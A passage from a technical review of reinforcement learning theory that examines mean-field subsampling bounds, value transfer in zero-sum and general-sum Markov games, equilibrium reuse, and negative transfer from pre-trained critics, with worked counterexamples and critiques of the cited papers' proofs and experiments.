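Values learned with a small group are too high here because a small group is more likely to end up lopsided, and the global agent can take advantage of that. Anand and colleagues state in an intermediate theorem that the values for two group sizes differ only in proportion to the difference between the groups' current shares. Everybody is undecided in this example, so the shares are the same and the theorem would make all the values equal. The excess still shrinks like 1/√k, so the example is consistent with the final bound, but the proof omits this source of error.

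### When every agent draws its own sample

A more serious problem arises when local agents also act. Suppose a billion local agents and a global agent each choose left or right at every step. A local agent gets a reward of 0.9 if it is on the global agent's side, and another 0.1 if the global agent is on the side the local agent prefers. Half of the local agents prefer left and half prefer right. The best policy sends everybody to the same side, which gives the local agents an average reward of 0.95 per step.

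Under SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, each agent goes to the side that most agents in its own sample prefer. The population is evenly split, so each sample is as likely to favour the left as the right. Only about half of the local agents end up with the global agent, and the reward is 0.5 per step. Increasing k doesn't help while k is still small compared with a billion. At γ = 0.9 the loss in value is about 4, whereas the stated bound at k = 100,000 is 1.4. So the bound can't hold in general for the algorithm as described.

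The proof outline covers a joint action computed from one sample, but in the algorithm each agent draws its own sample. Zhao and Li found the same difficulty with independent composition. If all agents used the same sample, they would almost always go to the same side. Anand and colleagues include variants with shared random numbers in an appendix. Anand and Qu's earlier method avoids the problem because only the global agent makes choices.

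*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) treats a case in which agents can't observe everything even in principle. The global agent sees k local agents at each step, and a local agent sees only its own state and the global agent's. Training alternates between improving the global agent's policy and improving the local policy, keeping the other fixed each time. In the left-right task, the local agents could go wherever they currently see the global agent, and the global agent could stay put.

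The guarantee is weaker, however. Training reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which changing only the global policy or only the shared local policy brings a gain of at most order 1/√k. Such an equilibrium may be far from the best joint policy, as with the two robots that both wait beside the heavy cart.

### What the method costs

Even where the bound holds, it is loose. With four states and five actions per local agent, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a very large population, it falls below 10, the largest possible value, only when k reaches about 2,800. The table for 2,800 agents would have more than 10⁴⁸ entries. The bound shows how the error shrinks as k grows, but a developer can't use it to choose a large enough k.

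Anand and colleagues emphasise the case in which k grows like log n. Computing time then grows only as a power of log n, an exponential improvement on earlier mean-field methods, but the error shrinks very slowly. Going from a million agents to a trillion doubles log n, which reduces the error by a factor of only 1.4.

The theory also requires a very large number, m, of simulated next states per update. With 20 combinations of state and action, m grows like k to the power of 23.5, which is more than 10¹⁶ at k = 5, while the simulations used only 20 next states per update.

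In one of these simulations, a global agent guides eight local agents around a six-by-six grid. Rewards rose as k approached eight, but they were only slightly lower with smaller samples than with the full group. The other simulation is a traffic problem in which controllers try to send enough vehicles onto a main road without congesting it. It was run with eight agents and with 50. Rewards again rose with k, and small samples took far less computing time.

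These results suggest that samples much smaller than the bound requires work. But 50 agents is not a very large population, and the traffic problem violates an assumption of the theorem. The theorem requires the global agent's next state to depend only on its own state and action, whereas the global state in the traffic problem is the rounded-up average of the local states.

### A few agents that everybody depends on

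Interchangeable agents can still differ in type. Anand and colleagues store an agent's type, such as "van" or "bicycle", as a fixed part of its state. Rewards and dynamics can then differ between types, and the bound barely changes, though the table grows. This works because each local agent contributes only 1/n of the average reward, so a sample that misses a rare type leaves out only a small part of that reward.

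Values learned for a small group stop working for a very large one when one agent matters to all the others. Suppose a dispatcher sends a fleet of 1,000 robots to store A or store B at every step. One robot holds the only key and always stays at the same store. The fleet earns a reward of 1 if the dispatcher sends it to that store and 0 otherwise.

Swapping the key robot with an ordinary robot from the other store makes the opposite decision correct, but it leaves every count unchanged if the counts ignore robot types. A mean-field value function that uses these counts therefore gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in one of them.

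Adding types distinguishes the two cases, but only by an entry of 0.1% in the list of shares. At γ = 0.9, sending the fleet to A has an action value of 10 if the key is there and 9 if it isn't. Under the theorem behind the sampling bound, action values for populations this similar can differ by at most 0.02, because the theorem assumes that one local agent's state can't affect another's reward.

Sampling makes matters worse, because a sample of ten contains the key robot only 1% of the time. If the key is equally likely to be at either store and the dispatcher otherwise has to guess, the expected value is 5.05 instead of 10. Having seen the key robot earlier doesn't help the dispatcher, since the policy has no memory.

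A developer who knows which robot holds the key can make its location part of the global state, which the dispatcher always sees. Each robot added this way multiplies the number of global states by the number of its own states, so this is practical for only a few robots.

Another extension uses a graphon, a smooth function that represents an infinitely large network, to describe how strongly different agents interact. *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound for sampled neighbours that again shrinks roughly like 1/√k. Anand and Qu caution that a graphon loses some information about the finite network it replaces; for example, a single key robot has no weight in an infinite population.

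### When the population behaves differently

A value function can also fail in a population of the same size if the population's policy changes. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, study this for agents that each pursue their own reward and are individually too small to affect the population. They assume that rewards and dynamics depend on the population only through a short summary, the average of some features of all agents' states and actions. The algorithm must learn these features from recorded data.

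An action's value depends on future summaries of the population as well as the current one. In a two-step example from the paper, everybody starts in the same place and goes left or right. An agent on the left then earns a reward equal to the share of the population that is also there. Going left is worth 1 if everybody else goes left and 0 if everybody else goes right, although the summary at the first step is the same in both cases. Makkar and colleagues therefore define values for a whole sequence of future summaries. A value stored without that sequence is specific to one population policy, just as a robot's value for pushing the cart is specific to one partner.

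To judge a new population policy from old records, they use the Bellman residual. This is the amount by which a value function violates the true Bellman equation at one step. For the values computed from a learned model, the error in a policy's total value equals the sum of its expected residuals along the path that the policy actually takes. The records only constrain residuals for populations that have already occurred, so the question is how large the error for a new population can be when the recorded residuals are small. The coverage coefficient answers it:

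C = largest value of (value error under the new policy)² / (mean squared residual in the records, summed over steps)

The maximum is taken over all candidate models that fit the records well. If C is 4 and the squared residual is 0.01, the value error is at most √0.04 = 0.2.

A one-step example shows what C depends on. Driving causes smog in a town, so each resident's reward is 1 minus the share of residents who drive. Under the policy being evaluated, 90% drive, so the true reward is 0.1.

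| Share driving in the records | Candidate models of the reward | C |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 1 − c × share, for any c | 20.25 |
| Always 20% | The same, plus a constant reward of 0.8 | Infinite |
| 20% in nine records out of ten, 90% in the tenth | The true model and the constant 0.8 | 10 |

In the top row, C is finite even though the records include no town where 90% drive. An error in c changes the prediction by 0.2 times that error in the records and by 0.9 times it under the new policy, so the ratio of the squared errors is always 20.25. The constant model makes C infinite because it fits the old records perfectly but is wrong by 0.7 under the new policy. Collecting more records of the same kind would never reveal this error. In the last row, one record in ten reveals it, and C is 10.

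C therefore measures whether the candidate models generalise correctly from the recorded populations to the new one, not simply whether these populations overlap. A developer can't calculate C from the records alone, because the true rewards and dynamics define the residuals.

Makkar and colleagues use C to bound how far a learned policy is from a Nash equilibrium. The records need to cover only one policy close to equilibrium and one good response to it, not every possible deviation. Part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded episodes. Another part shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of agents observed at each step, and recording more episodes doesn't reduce it.

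The theory also assumes that the population can change how likely a transition is but not whether it is possible. So it doesn't cover a road that becomes completely blocked once enough drivers use it.

The full algorithm is too slow to run, so the experiment tests only the learned summary. Agents choose routes through a network, and a route gives a lower reward when its roads are crowded. There are 400 combinations of origin, destination and route but only 56 roads, so the 56 traffic loads, one per road, contain everything that matters about the population.

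With 200,000 records and 1,024 observed agents per record, a network that learned its own summary of the population predicted rewards better than one that averaged the raw agent descriptions, and much of the advantage carried over to the policies computed from the predictions. Both did better than a network that ignored the population. The network with the learned summary also did better than one of almost equal size that received all 400 shares, even though the shares contain strictly more information. Makkar and colleagues attribute this to noise in the 400 separately estimated shares and to the second network having to discover the road loads by itself.

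Because the game lasts one step, its values are just immediate rewards. The experiment supports learning a short description of the population, but it doesn't test whether values that depend on the population's future behaviour can be reused.

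## Do the guarantees hold when the other agents are opponents?

Makkar and colleagues' agents each pursue their own reward, but none is large enough to harm another. An opponent can harm an agent and often gains by doing so. Suppose a company trains a guard robot against an intruder robot and then changes the layout of the building. The earlier bounds compare the best that one decision maker can do in two tasks, but the guard and the intruder are two decision makers with opposite goals.

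The case of opposing agents is manageable if the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A single value function then describes both players, with player 1 trying to raise the value and player 2 trying to lower it. The problem is harder when the players' interests conflict only in part.

### The Bellman equation with an opponent

When both players move at the same time, a predictable player usually loses, so each may choose its action at random with carefully chosen probabilities. The value of a payoff table, written val, is the highest average payoff that player 1 can guarantee whatever player 2 does. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley put this value in the place of the maximum:

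V(s) = val over a and b of [R(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′)]

where a is player 1's action and b is player 2's.

The derivation of the value-gap bound relied on the fact that if no entry in a list changes by more than Δ, neither does the largest entry. The value of a payoff table has the same property, and *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) gives a short proof. For any fixed pair of strategies, the expected payoff is a weighted average of the table's entries, so it changes by at most Δ. If player 1 keeps the strategy that guaranteed the old value, it still guarantees at least that value minus Δ, so the value can't fall by more than Δ. Swapping the old and new tables in this argument shows that the value can't rise by more than Δ either.

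The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so the value gap is still at most (ε_R + γ ε_P V_mid) / (1 − γ), where ε_R and ε_P now cover every pair of actions. Payoffs in zero-sum games are often negative, so V_mid should be half the spread of the stored values. Lobel and Parr's tighter formula holds for every fixed pair of policies, so it also applies here once the rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

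Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, solves a small example by hand. The game alternates between two states whatever the players do, and γ is 0.9. Player 1 receives these payoffs:

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up | 1 | −1 |
| A | Down | −1 | 1 |
| B | Up | 0 | 3 |
| B | Down | 2 | −1 |

The tables for A and B have values of 0 and 1, respectively. So V(A) = 0.9 V(B) and V(B) = 1 + 0.9 V(A), which gives V(A) ≈ 4.74 and V(B) ≈ 5.26.

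Suppose the last payoff now changes from −1 to 0. The value of B's table rises to 1.2, and the two state values rise to 5.68 and 6.32. The largest value gap is 1.05, while the bound is 1/0.1 = 10. The bound is loose because the changed payoff occurs in only one of the two states, and the players reach it only about a fifth of the time in that state.

A bound on the transfer loss follows from a result in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2013). The result applies to any table of Q-values. The table's residual is the largest amount by which it violates the game's Bellman equation, and the true Q-values are within residual/(1 − γ) of the table. If player 1 computes its policy from the table, it guarantees at least the game's value minus 2 × residual/(1 − γ). When the table holds the old game's Q-values, its residual in the new game is at most ε_R +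 γ ε_P V_mid, so the transfer loss is at most twice the value-gap bound, just as for a single agent. In the example, player 1's old policy still guarantees 4.74 and 5.26, so it loses at most 1.05, while the bound is 20.

Lagoudakis and Parr regard such results more as motivation than as a practical tool, because nobody can compute the residual over a large state space.

### What happens when the opponent changes?

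A stored value could be far too high when the agent has a new teammate. A minimax value, as defined by Shapley's equation, is safer because it is a lower bound on player 1's expected return. If the new opponent has the same actions and abilities as the old one, player 1's minimax policy earns at least this much on average, even against behaviour that never occurred in training.

Values learned against one particular opponent offer no such protection. In another of Garrido-Merchán's calculations for the same game, player 1 plays up 80% of the time and player 2 plays left 25% of the time. Player 1's policy then earns 6.71 from state A, well above the game's value of 4.74, but an opponent that exploits the policy can hold it to −1.26. The 6.71 was earned against a weak opponent, so a developer who stored it as the policy's value would greatly overestimate what the policy guarantees.

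Garrido-Merchán therefore recommends measuring exploitability, the gap between the game's value and what a policy earns against its most damaging opponent. Here the exploitability is 6.

A player that knows something about its opponent can aim for more than the guaranteed minimum. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, learn Q-values against each of several fixed opponents. If the next opponent is equally likely to be either of two, the agent averages the two sets of Q-values and picks the action with the highest average, without further training. The average can be too high, because each Q-value assumes that the agent will play the right reply to that opponent from the next step on, even if it can't yet tell which one it faces. The method still transferred well in a small soccer game and a social dilemma. With a classifier that guessed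 the opponent during play, it did better on average than training directly against the mixture, though its results varied more.

### Successor features against an opponent

In *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games*, Amatya and colleagues recompute stored values for a new reward in zero-sum games where the players take turns. Player 2 sees player 1's move before responding, so neither needs to randomise. For each earlier task, they store a pair of policies, one per player, and the pair's successor features.

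If two reward functions differ by at most δ for every state and pair of actions, the value of a fixed pair of policies differs by at most δ/(1 − γ). The paper's appendix gives a bound of 2δ/(1 − γ) on the difference in value between an old optimal pair and the new optimum. Both match the single-agent bounds for a change in rewards alone.

To combine several stored pairs, Amatya and colleagues propose a game version of GPI:

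π(s) = the action a that maximises (min over b and i of Qⁱ(s, a, b))

Here Qⁱ is the value of stored pair i under the new reward. Single-agent GPI trusts the highest score that any stored policy gives an action, whereas this rule trusts the lowest. The accompanying theorem states that if the stored values are within ε of the correct ones, then

Q^π(s, a, b) ≥ min over i of Qⁱ(s, a, b) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

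The inequality compares the new policy only with the lowest stored value, although the paper's text describes this as performing no worse than any of the stored policies. If three stored pairs have values of 10, 8 and 1, the guaranteed value is 1, and adding a fourth pair can never raise it. The appendix then bounds the loss by the distance to any chosen stored task, including the nearest, but the stated inequality would support only a bound based on the most distant one.

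Even the weaker guarantee can fail when player 2 has no choices. Suppose a robot enters a hall containing a red key and a blue key. One stored policy takes the red key and opens the red door, and the other takes the blue key and opens the blue door. Both earn 10, while leaving at once earns 1. Taking one key and then following the other policy earns nothing, so the lowest value of taking either key across the two policies is 0, and the robot leaves. Ignoring discounting, the step into the hall is worth 10 under both stored policies but only 1 under the new one. The error in the proof is treating the lowest of several values as at least as large as each of them.

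Player 1 can keep GPI's guarantee by using a worst-case rule. It calculates how well each of its stored policies would do under the new reward if player 2 did the most harm it could, then chooses the action with the highest of these worst-case scores. Player 1 is then guaranteed at least as much as its best stored policy guarantees.

Successor features don't supply worst-case scores. Suppose a pursuer learned to block exit 1 because the evader wanted to go there. If the reward moves to exit 2, the stored sums are still based on a pursuer that runs to exit 1, so they make exit 2 look safer than it is. The dot product gives the correct value of the old pair of policies, but a good opponent would change its policy when the reward changed.

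### Pursuit on a five-by-five grid

Amatya and colleagues test their method on a pursuit game of this kind. An evader tries to reach an exit before a pursuer catches it, and the features are the distance between the two, the distance to each exit, and a bonus for reaching each exit. Each new task shifts the weights to a different exit. The main baseline is minimax-Q, which learns the values in Shapley's equation from experience and starts from scratch on each task.

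With fixed starting positions, the method produced a working policy for the second exit without any training on it. The third exit took 10,000 further iterations, and minimax-Q did not find a comparable policy in the same number. This success depended on tuning, as transfer brought no improvement in a preliminary test without the bonus for reaching an exit.

A harder test used nine starting positions and moved the exit further from its Task 1 position with each task. By Task 4, it was in the row where both players start. Amatya and colleagues added two more methods to the comparison: probabilistic policy reuse, which follows old policies part of the time while it learns, and a version of their own method that returns to heavy exploration at the start of each task. The table shows how far each method's values were from those of minimax-Q after 2,000 episodes.

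| Task | Episodes on this task | Minimax-Q | Successor features | Successor features, exploration reset | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.535 | 0.070 | 0.345 | 1.030 |
| 2 | 2,000 | – | 0.128 | 0.345 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.141 | 0.331 | 0.612 |
| 3 | 2,000 | – | 0.458 | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.870 | 0.621 | 0.355 | 1.307 |
| 4 | 2,000 | – | 0.448 | 0.440 | 0.180 |

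Successor features gave a clear head start on Tasks 2 and 3, but the initial discrepancy grew from 0.070 to 0.621 as the exit moved away. After 2,000 episodes, policy reuse was closer to the reference than successor features were on all three tasks. On Task 3, the successor-feature agent moved further from the reference with more training.

It's hard to tell how much of this is real error, because the reference was also learned. The reference's evader won from eight of the nine starting positions, including some where the pursuer had the advantage, which suggests that its pursuer played poorly. Two players on 25 squares have only 625 joint positions, so value iteration could have computed the exact values and exploitability.

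The win rates have the weakness that Garrido-Merchán describes, because both players in each game used the same algorithm. Before any training on Task 2, the successor-feature evader won from every starting position, which may mean that the evader was good or that the pursuer was bad. The paper also reports more efficient paths, but many of its efficiency scores are above 1, which is impossible under the formula it gives.

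### When interests conflict only in part

Suppose two warehouse robots belong to different owners, and at each step each robot can clear the other's path. This help is worth 1 to the robot that receives it. In the old task, the helper also earns 0.01 for its trouble, and in the new task it pays 0.01. The cells give the payoffs to robot 1 and robot 2:

| Task | Robot 1 | Robot 2 helps | Robot 2 doesn't help |
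|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Helps | 1.01, 1.01 | 0.01, 1 |
| Old | Doesn't help | 1, 0.01 | 0, 0 |
| New | Helps | 0.99, 0.99 | −0.01, 1 |
| New | Doesn't help | 1, −0.01 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs come from a counterexample in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020). In the old task, each robot gains 0.01 by helping, whatever the other does, so both help. In the new task, each loses 0.01 by helping, so neither does. Each outcome is the only Nash equilibrium of its task, meaning the only combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone.

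No payoff changed by more than 0.02, so the zero-sum bound would allow each robot's equilibrium value at γ = 0.9 to change by at most 0.2. If the robots' policies can't depend on past moves, that value falls from 10.1 to 0. Replacing 0.01 with one millionth makes the change in payoffs tiny, but the value still falls by more than 10.

A single controller that maximised the robots' total would barely be affected, since the best total only falls from 20.2 to 19.8. The jump happens because the robots choose separately. In a zero-sum game, player 1 can keep its old strategy and lose almost nothing whatever player 2 does. Here, robot 1's value depends on robot 2's help, so a change of 0.02 in robot 2's incentive makes robot 1 lose a full point per step.

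One guarantee still holds when all players reuse an old equilibrium. None of them can gain more than the usual transfer-loss bound by deviating alone. In *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021) fix every player's policy except one, so that player faces a single-agent problem, to which the bound applies. If both robots keep helping in the new task, the bound is 0.4, and a robot that stops helping while the other continues actually gains 0.1.

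Subramanian and colleagues show that in zero-sum games this also keeps the value close to the new game's value, but they leave the question open for other games. It can fail there, as in the example of the helping robots, whose old policies are worth 9.9 each in the new task, while the only equilibrium is worth 0.

Stored Q-values also contain less information in such games. Garrido-Merchán cites a 2005 result by Zinkevich and colleagues, who constructed two games with identical Q-values but different equilibria. A player that randomises in equilibrium must be indifferent between the actions it uses, so those actions have equal Q-values, which don't determine how often to play each one. A developer who wants to reuse an equilibrium has to store the policies too.

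### Reusing an equilibrium

Many learning algorithms for games treat the current Q-values in a state as a payoff table and compute an equilibrium of that table at every visit. This is slow, because even in a small two-player grid world, an algorithm may solve about 10,000 such tables per state. Hu, Gao and An (2015) noticed in *Accelerating Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Equilibrium Transfer* that the equilibrium often barely changes between visits, because each visit updates only one entry of the table.

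Their method keeps the last equilibrium p for each state and first checks how much any player could gain by deviating from it in the current table:

gain = max over players i and actions aᵢ of [Uᵢ(aᵢ, p₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(p)]

Here Uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, and p₋ᵢ is what the other players do under p. If the gain is at most a threshold τ, the players reuse p. Otherwise the algorithm computes a new equilibrium. The check takes little computation because it only compares each player's actions against fixed opponents.

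Hu and colleagues call this gain the transfer loss, but it measures the incentive to deviate, not the value players lose by reusing the equilibrium, and the two can be very different. For the robots, the gain from deviating is only 0.01 whichever task comes first, so a threshold of 0.02 would allow reuse. Robots that used to help would go on helping in the new task and earn 0.99 per step instead of 0. If the tasks came in the opposite order, they would go on refusing to help and earn 0 instead of 1.01.

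The paper proves that Nash-Q, an algorithm of this kind, still converges if τ shrinks to zero over time. The proof assumes that every payoff table has a saddle point, an equilibrium at which no player loses if the others deviate. It also assumes that no reused equilibrium is better for any player than the saddle point, which rules out the robots that go on helping. For a fixed τ, the same inequality allows a lasting error of 2γτ/(1 − γ). The grid-world experiments used γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, which gives an error of 0.18, compared with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal.

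Reuse cut Nash-Q's time to convergence by 96.4% in one grid world and 87.7% in another. In a game between an attacker and a defender, it cut minimax-Q's time from 25.46 to 0.74 seconds. Within a 20-minute limit, Nash-Q could handle three players in a gambling game without reuse and nine with it. The proportion of time saved shrinks as players are added, because the check must succeed for every player.

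Reuse did not lower rewards. Algorithms based on correlated equilibria, in which the players may coordinate their random choices, reached the best rewards only with reuse. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because a payoff table can have several equilibria. Recomputing may switch between them from one visit to the next, while reuse keeps the players on the same one.

All this reuse took place within a single learning run, so the experiments don't show how well an equilibrium transfers to a new task. A developer could apply the same check to a new task by keeping all players but one on their old policies, training the remaining player on the new task, and measuring how much it gains. This takes one single-agent training run per player. Small gains for every player would show that the old equilibrium is stable on the new task, but it could still be a poor one.

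## When does starting from a pre-trained value function harm learning?

A single player trained on a new task, as that check requires, can start from its old values or from scratch. If the old values are wrong, further experience can correct them, so even a bad start may do no lasting damage. But correction takes time and sometimes never happens. Reuse that leads to slower learning or a worse result than starting from scratch is called negative transfer.

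### How to measure benefit and harm

Researchers compare the learning curves of a pre-trained and a fresh agent by the reward before any training on the target task, the number of steps needed to reach some threshold, and the final reward. *Matrix-Space Reinforcement Learning for Reusing Local Transition Geometry* (2026) sets the sensible standard that pre-training should improve early learning and reach the threshold sooner without lowering the final reward. Hu, Gao and An (2015), in *Learning in Multi-agent Systems with Sparse Interactions*, also measure the total reward collected during training.

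These measures can conflict. Suppose that over 1,000 episodes, a fresh team's reward rises steadily from 0 to 100 and a pre-trained team's from 40 to 80. The pre-trained team reaches a threshold of 60 first, after 500 episodes instead of 600, and collects more reward in total. But the fresh team reaches 75 first, after 750 episodes instead of 875, and finishes with a higher reward. A paper that reports only one threshold could make pre-training look helpful or harmful, depending on the threshold.

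Average success can also understate harm. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) studies learned corrections to a robot's actions, which are policies and not value functions. It counts the test runs that a correction turned from failure to success separately from those it turned from success to failure, and the same could be done for value functions. After training on only two tasks, one correction method lowered success on 18 other tasks from 23.0% to 5.4%. It turned 4.1% of runs from failure to success and 21.6% from success to failure. A second method lowered average success by only 3.5 points, but it still turned 14.2% of runs from success to failure, which was partly offset by the 10.7% it turned from failure to success. Training on more tasks reduced the harm.

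### How wrong values hold learning back

An agent corrects its estimate of an action's value only if it tries the action. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at every step, with γ = 0.9. In the old task, the right button gives a reward of 0.5 and the left gives none, so the stored action values are 5 for right and 4.5 for left. In the new task, the left button gives 1 and the right still gives 0.5. The agent presses the right button and receives 0.5, which matches its estimate of 5. If it never tries the left button, its discounted return is 5 instead of 10.

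Suppose the agent presses a random button on 1% of steps and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new target. It then needs to press the left button seven times before that button's estimate overtakes the other's, which takes about 1,400 steps on average.

If a fresh agent starts both estimates at 10, the highest possible value here, as RMax would, it presses the right button at most once before switching. If it starts them at zero, it could be stuck for longer than the pre-trained agent if it presses the right button first. So whether the old values count as harmful depends partly on the fresh agent's initial estimates.

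An error in one value also spreads to others, because each Bellman update uses the estimate for the next state. This matters most when the scale of the rewards changes. For example, if the robot with the cart has γ = 0.99 and the new task gives a reward of 0.01 per step in the workshop instead of 1, the best policy is the same, so the transfer loss is zero. But the stored action values in the workshop are still 100 for waiting and 99.01 for pushing.

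The robot starts with a perfect policy and waits, but each update lowers its estimate for waiting by about 0.1. After eleven updates, that estimate is below 99.01, and the robot wrongly pushes the cart out of the workshop. All the estimates must fall from about 100 to about 1 to be correct. To guarantee the same accuracy, value iteration needs about 457 more rounds from the old values than from zero, because the starting error is 99 instead of 1.

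The arithmetic in these examples shows that both mechanisms exist for agents that store their values in a table. Experiments are needed to determine how much they matter for large networks. *SMAC* (2026) describes a related danger for actor-critic methods, in which training moves the policy towards actions that the critic overrates, and learning may diverge.

Learning can also recover from a poor starting value function. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately started critics at wrong values in a small problem, while the policy and rewards kept changing. Over 2,000 iterations, the average squared value error fell from 5.88 to 0.001. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested whether training on one goal would bias an agent against a second goal in a different room. The pre-trained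 agent needed about 21% fewer episodes than a fresh one. Its upper level chose subgoals and its lower level reached them, so it could keep its skill at reaching places while the upper level explored.

### The values of the wrong policy

Pre-trained values can be unhelpful even if the task doesn't change. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) studied single robot arms on six simulated tasks, such as placing a can or fitting a tool onto a peg. Every run started from the same pre-trained policy, but the Q-function was either pre-trained on recorded data or randomly initialized.

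Pre-training the Q-function helped little or not at all, and it slowed learning on several tasks. Where it helped early on, the advantage disappeared with more training.

Dong and colleagues argue that learning suffers because the pre-trained Q-function has learned the values of the old policy, while further learning needs the values of a better one. To check this, they trained a policy to nearly 100% success and its Q-function to convergence, then measured how often that Q-function preferred the best policy's actions to the old policy's. It did not match the Q-function that online learning produces, and three ways of maximising values on the recorded data failed to close the gap.

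The mismatch is therefore well supported, but whether it causes the harm is less certain, because the two Q-functions ranked actions quite similarly. Dong and colleagues also suspect a lack of variety, since a single policy tends to choose similar actions in the same situation, so its Q-function sees few alternatives to compare. To address this, they train several policies on the same behaviour, run them all in the environment, and start learning from the pooled experience. This improved fine-tuning by 26% on average over ordinary Q-function pre-training, which fits the lack-of-variety explanation, though it also requires the extra runs.

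### A critic that started ahead and fell behind

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested pre-trained critics on new tasks, again with one robot at a time. A general-purpose robot policy proposes 32 actions, and the critic picks the one with the highest value. The policy stays frozen, so only the critic learns. They compared a critic pre-trained on 64 tasks of picking up objects in simulated homes with one that started from random values. Both then learned on new scenes and on new objects.

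The pre-trained critic began with a much higher success rate, but the fresh critic had caught up after one round of training and was ahead on both kinds of task from then on. Transfer was clearly positive if judged by initial performance, but negative if judged by the later results.

The same paper also has good evidence for using such critics without further training. As the number of training tasks grew from 64 to 144, success at picking up wine bottles, which never appeared in training, rose from 0.24 to 0.44. The added tasks included soap dispensers, which have a similar shape. So a critic can rank actions well on an unfamiliar task and still be a poor starting point for learning it.

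Korniak and colleagues suggest that the critic may have lost plasticity, meaning that long training has made the network less able to fit new targets, but they leave identifying the cause to future work. One could test this explanation by training both critics on the same recordings with the same fixed targets. If the pre-trained critic still learned more slowly, the cause would be the network itself. Otherwise, the cause would more likely be the old values, through the targets they produce and the actions they select.

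### Reusing a critic without starting from it

A new team can learn from an old critic without adopting its value estimates. *ASALT* (Akula, Perepu and colleagues, 2026) freezes the old actors and critics and trains new ones beside them. Small networks called adapters convert the new team's observations and overall state into inputs of the size the old networks take. The new networks receive the new team's own inputs along with signals from the old networks' middle layers, which are scaled by learned weights.

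The new critic therefore makes its own value estimates and can learn to ignore the old critic. Akula and colleagues also normalise rewards before transferring signals between critics, in case the two tasks use different scales. This is sensible given the cart example, but none of their three ablations removes the normalisation, so its effect is unknown.

Two experiments tested for negative transfer between StarCraft battles that call for different tactics. In the first, agents trained with three marines moved to an army of eight units of two types. In the second, agents trained in a battle of ten marines against eleven moved to a map called "corridor". The table gives the steps needed to reach 80% of the final reward, relative to training from scratch, and the final win rates.

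| Method | Three marines to mixed army: steps | Win rate | Ten marines to corridor: steps | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| ASALT | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| LA-QTransformer | 1.18 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 0.71 |
| CORAL | 0.89 | 0.62 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| DANN | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| CycleGAN | 0.96 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.76 |

LA-QTransformer is an earlier method for transfer between teams, and the other three methods come from single-agent transfer. On the corridor map, all four showed negative transfer, ending 12 to 18 points below training from scratch. ASALT learned two to three times as fast as training from scratch and ended at about the same level.

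The speed comparisons warrant some caution. Akula and colleagues don't make clear which method's final reward is used to set the 80% threshold. If each method has its own threshold, DANN has to reach a win rate of only 0.62 on the corridor map, while training from scratch has to reach 0.71. The three-marine transfer also appears in another table in the paper, with step counts in units ten times as large. In that table, LA-QTransformer needs 29% fewer steps than training from scratch, instead of 18% more.

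The transfer from three marines to eight is the most direct evidence about critics. Transferring both the actors and the critic helped the team learn faster at first and more steadily, but transferring only the actors gave a slightly better final result. Akula and colleagues suggest that the old value estimates were less relevant in a much larger state space, where agents had to relearn how to coordinate, while policies adapted more easily. This explanation is a conjecture, and the paper gives no figures for the difference. The paper also describes the version with both adapters as consistently better in its learning curves for the same transfer, so the drawback can't be large.

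The old critic was frozen and the new one was a fresh network, so loss of plasticity in the old critic can't explain a lower final result here.

ASALT cut the number of steps for this transfer from 510,000 to 54,000, a factor of more than nine, but computing time fell only from 49 hours to 27, or to 24 without the critic's adapter. The number of steps matters more for robots that learn in the real world, while computing time matters more for a team in a simulator that takes little compute to run.

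### Learning how much to trust each critic

If several old critics are available, an agent can learn how much weight to give each of them. Sahabandu, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for Fast Autonomy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the value of a state in the new task as

V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) + … + w_N V_N(s)

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The old critics stay fixed. The agent trains a new actor and adjusts only the N weights, so it has far less to learn than a value for every state. After each step, the rule in the paper's text changes each weight in proportion to

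√wᵢ × [r + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)]

and then rescales the weights so that they still add up to 1.

The tests used one agent in two grid worlds. Critics learned with different obstacles, and the new tasks combined those obstacles. The table shows one of the four new tasks on each grid:

| Grid | Method | Reward in episode 100 | Episodes to match the baseline's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | Ordinary actor-critic | 84.25 | 94 |
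| 5 × 5 | Weighted critics | 89.37 | 9 |
| 16 × 16 | Ordinary actor-critic | −223.89 | 100 |
| 16 × 16 | Weighted critics | −82.40 | 22 |

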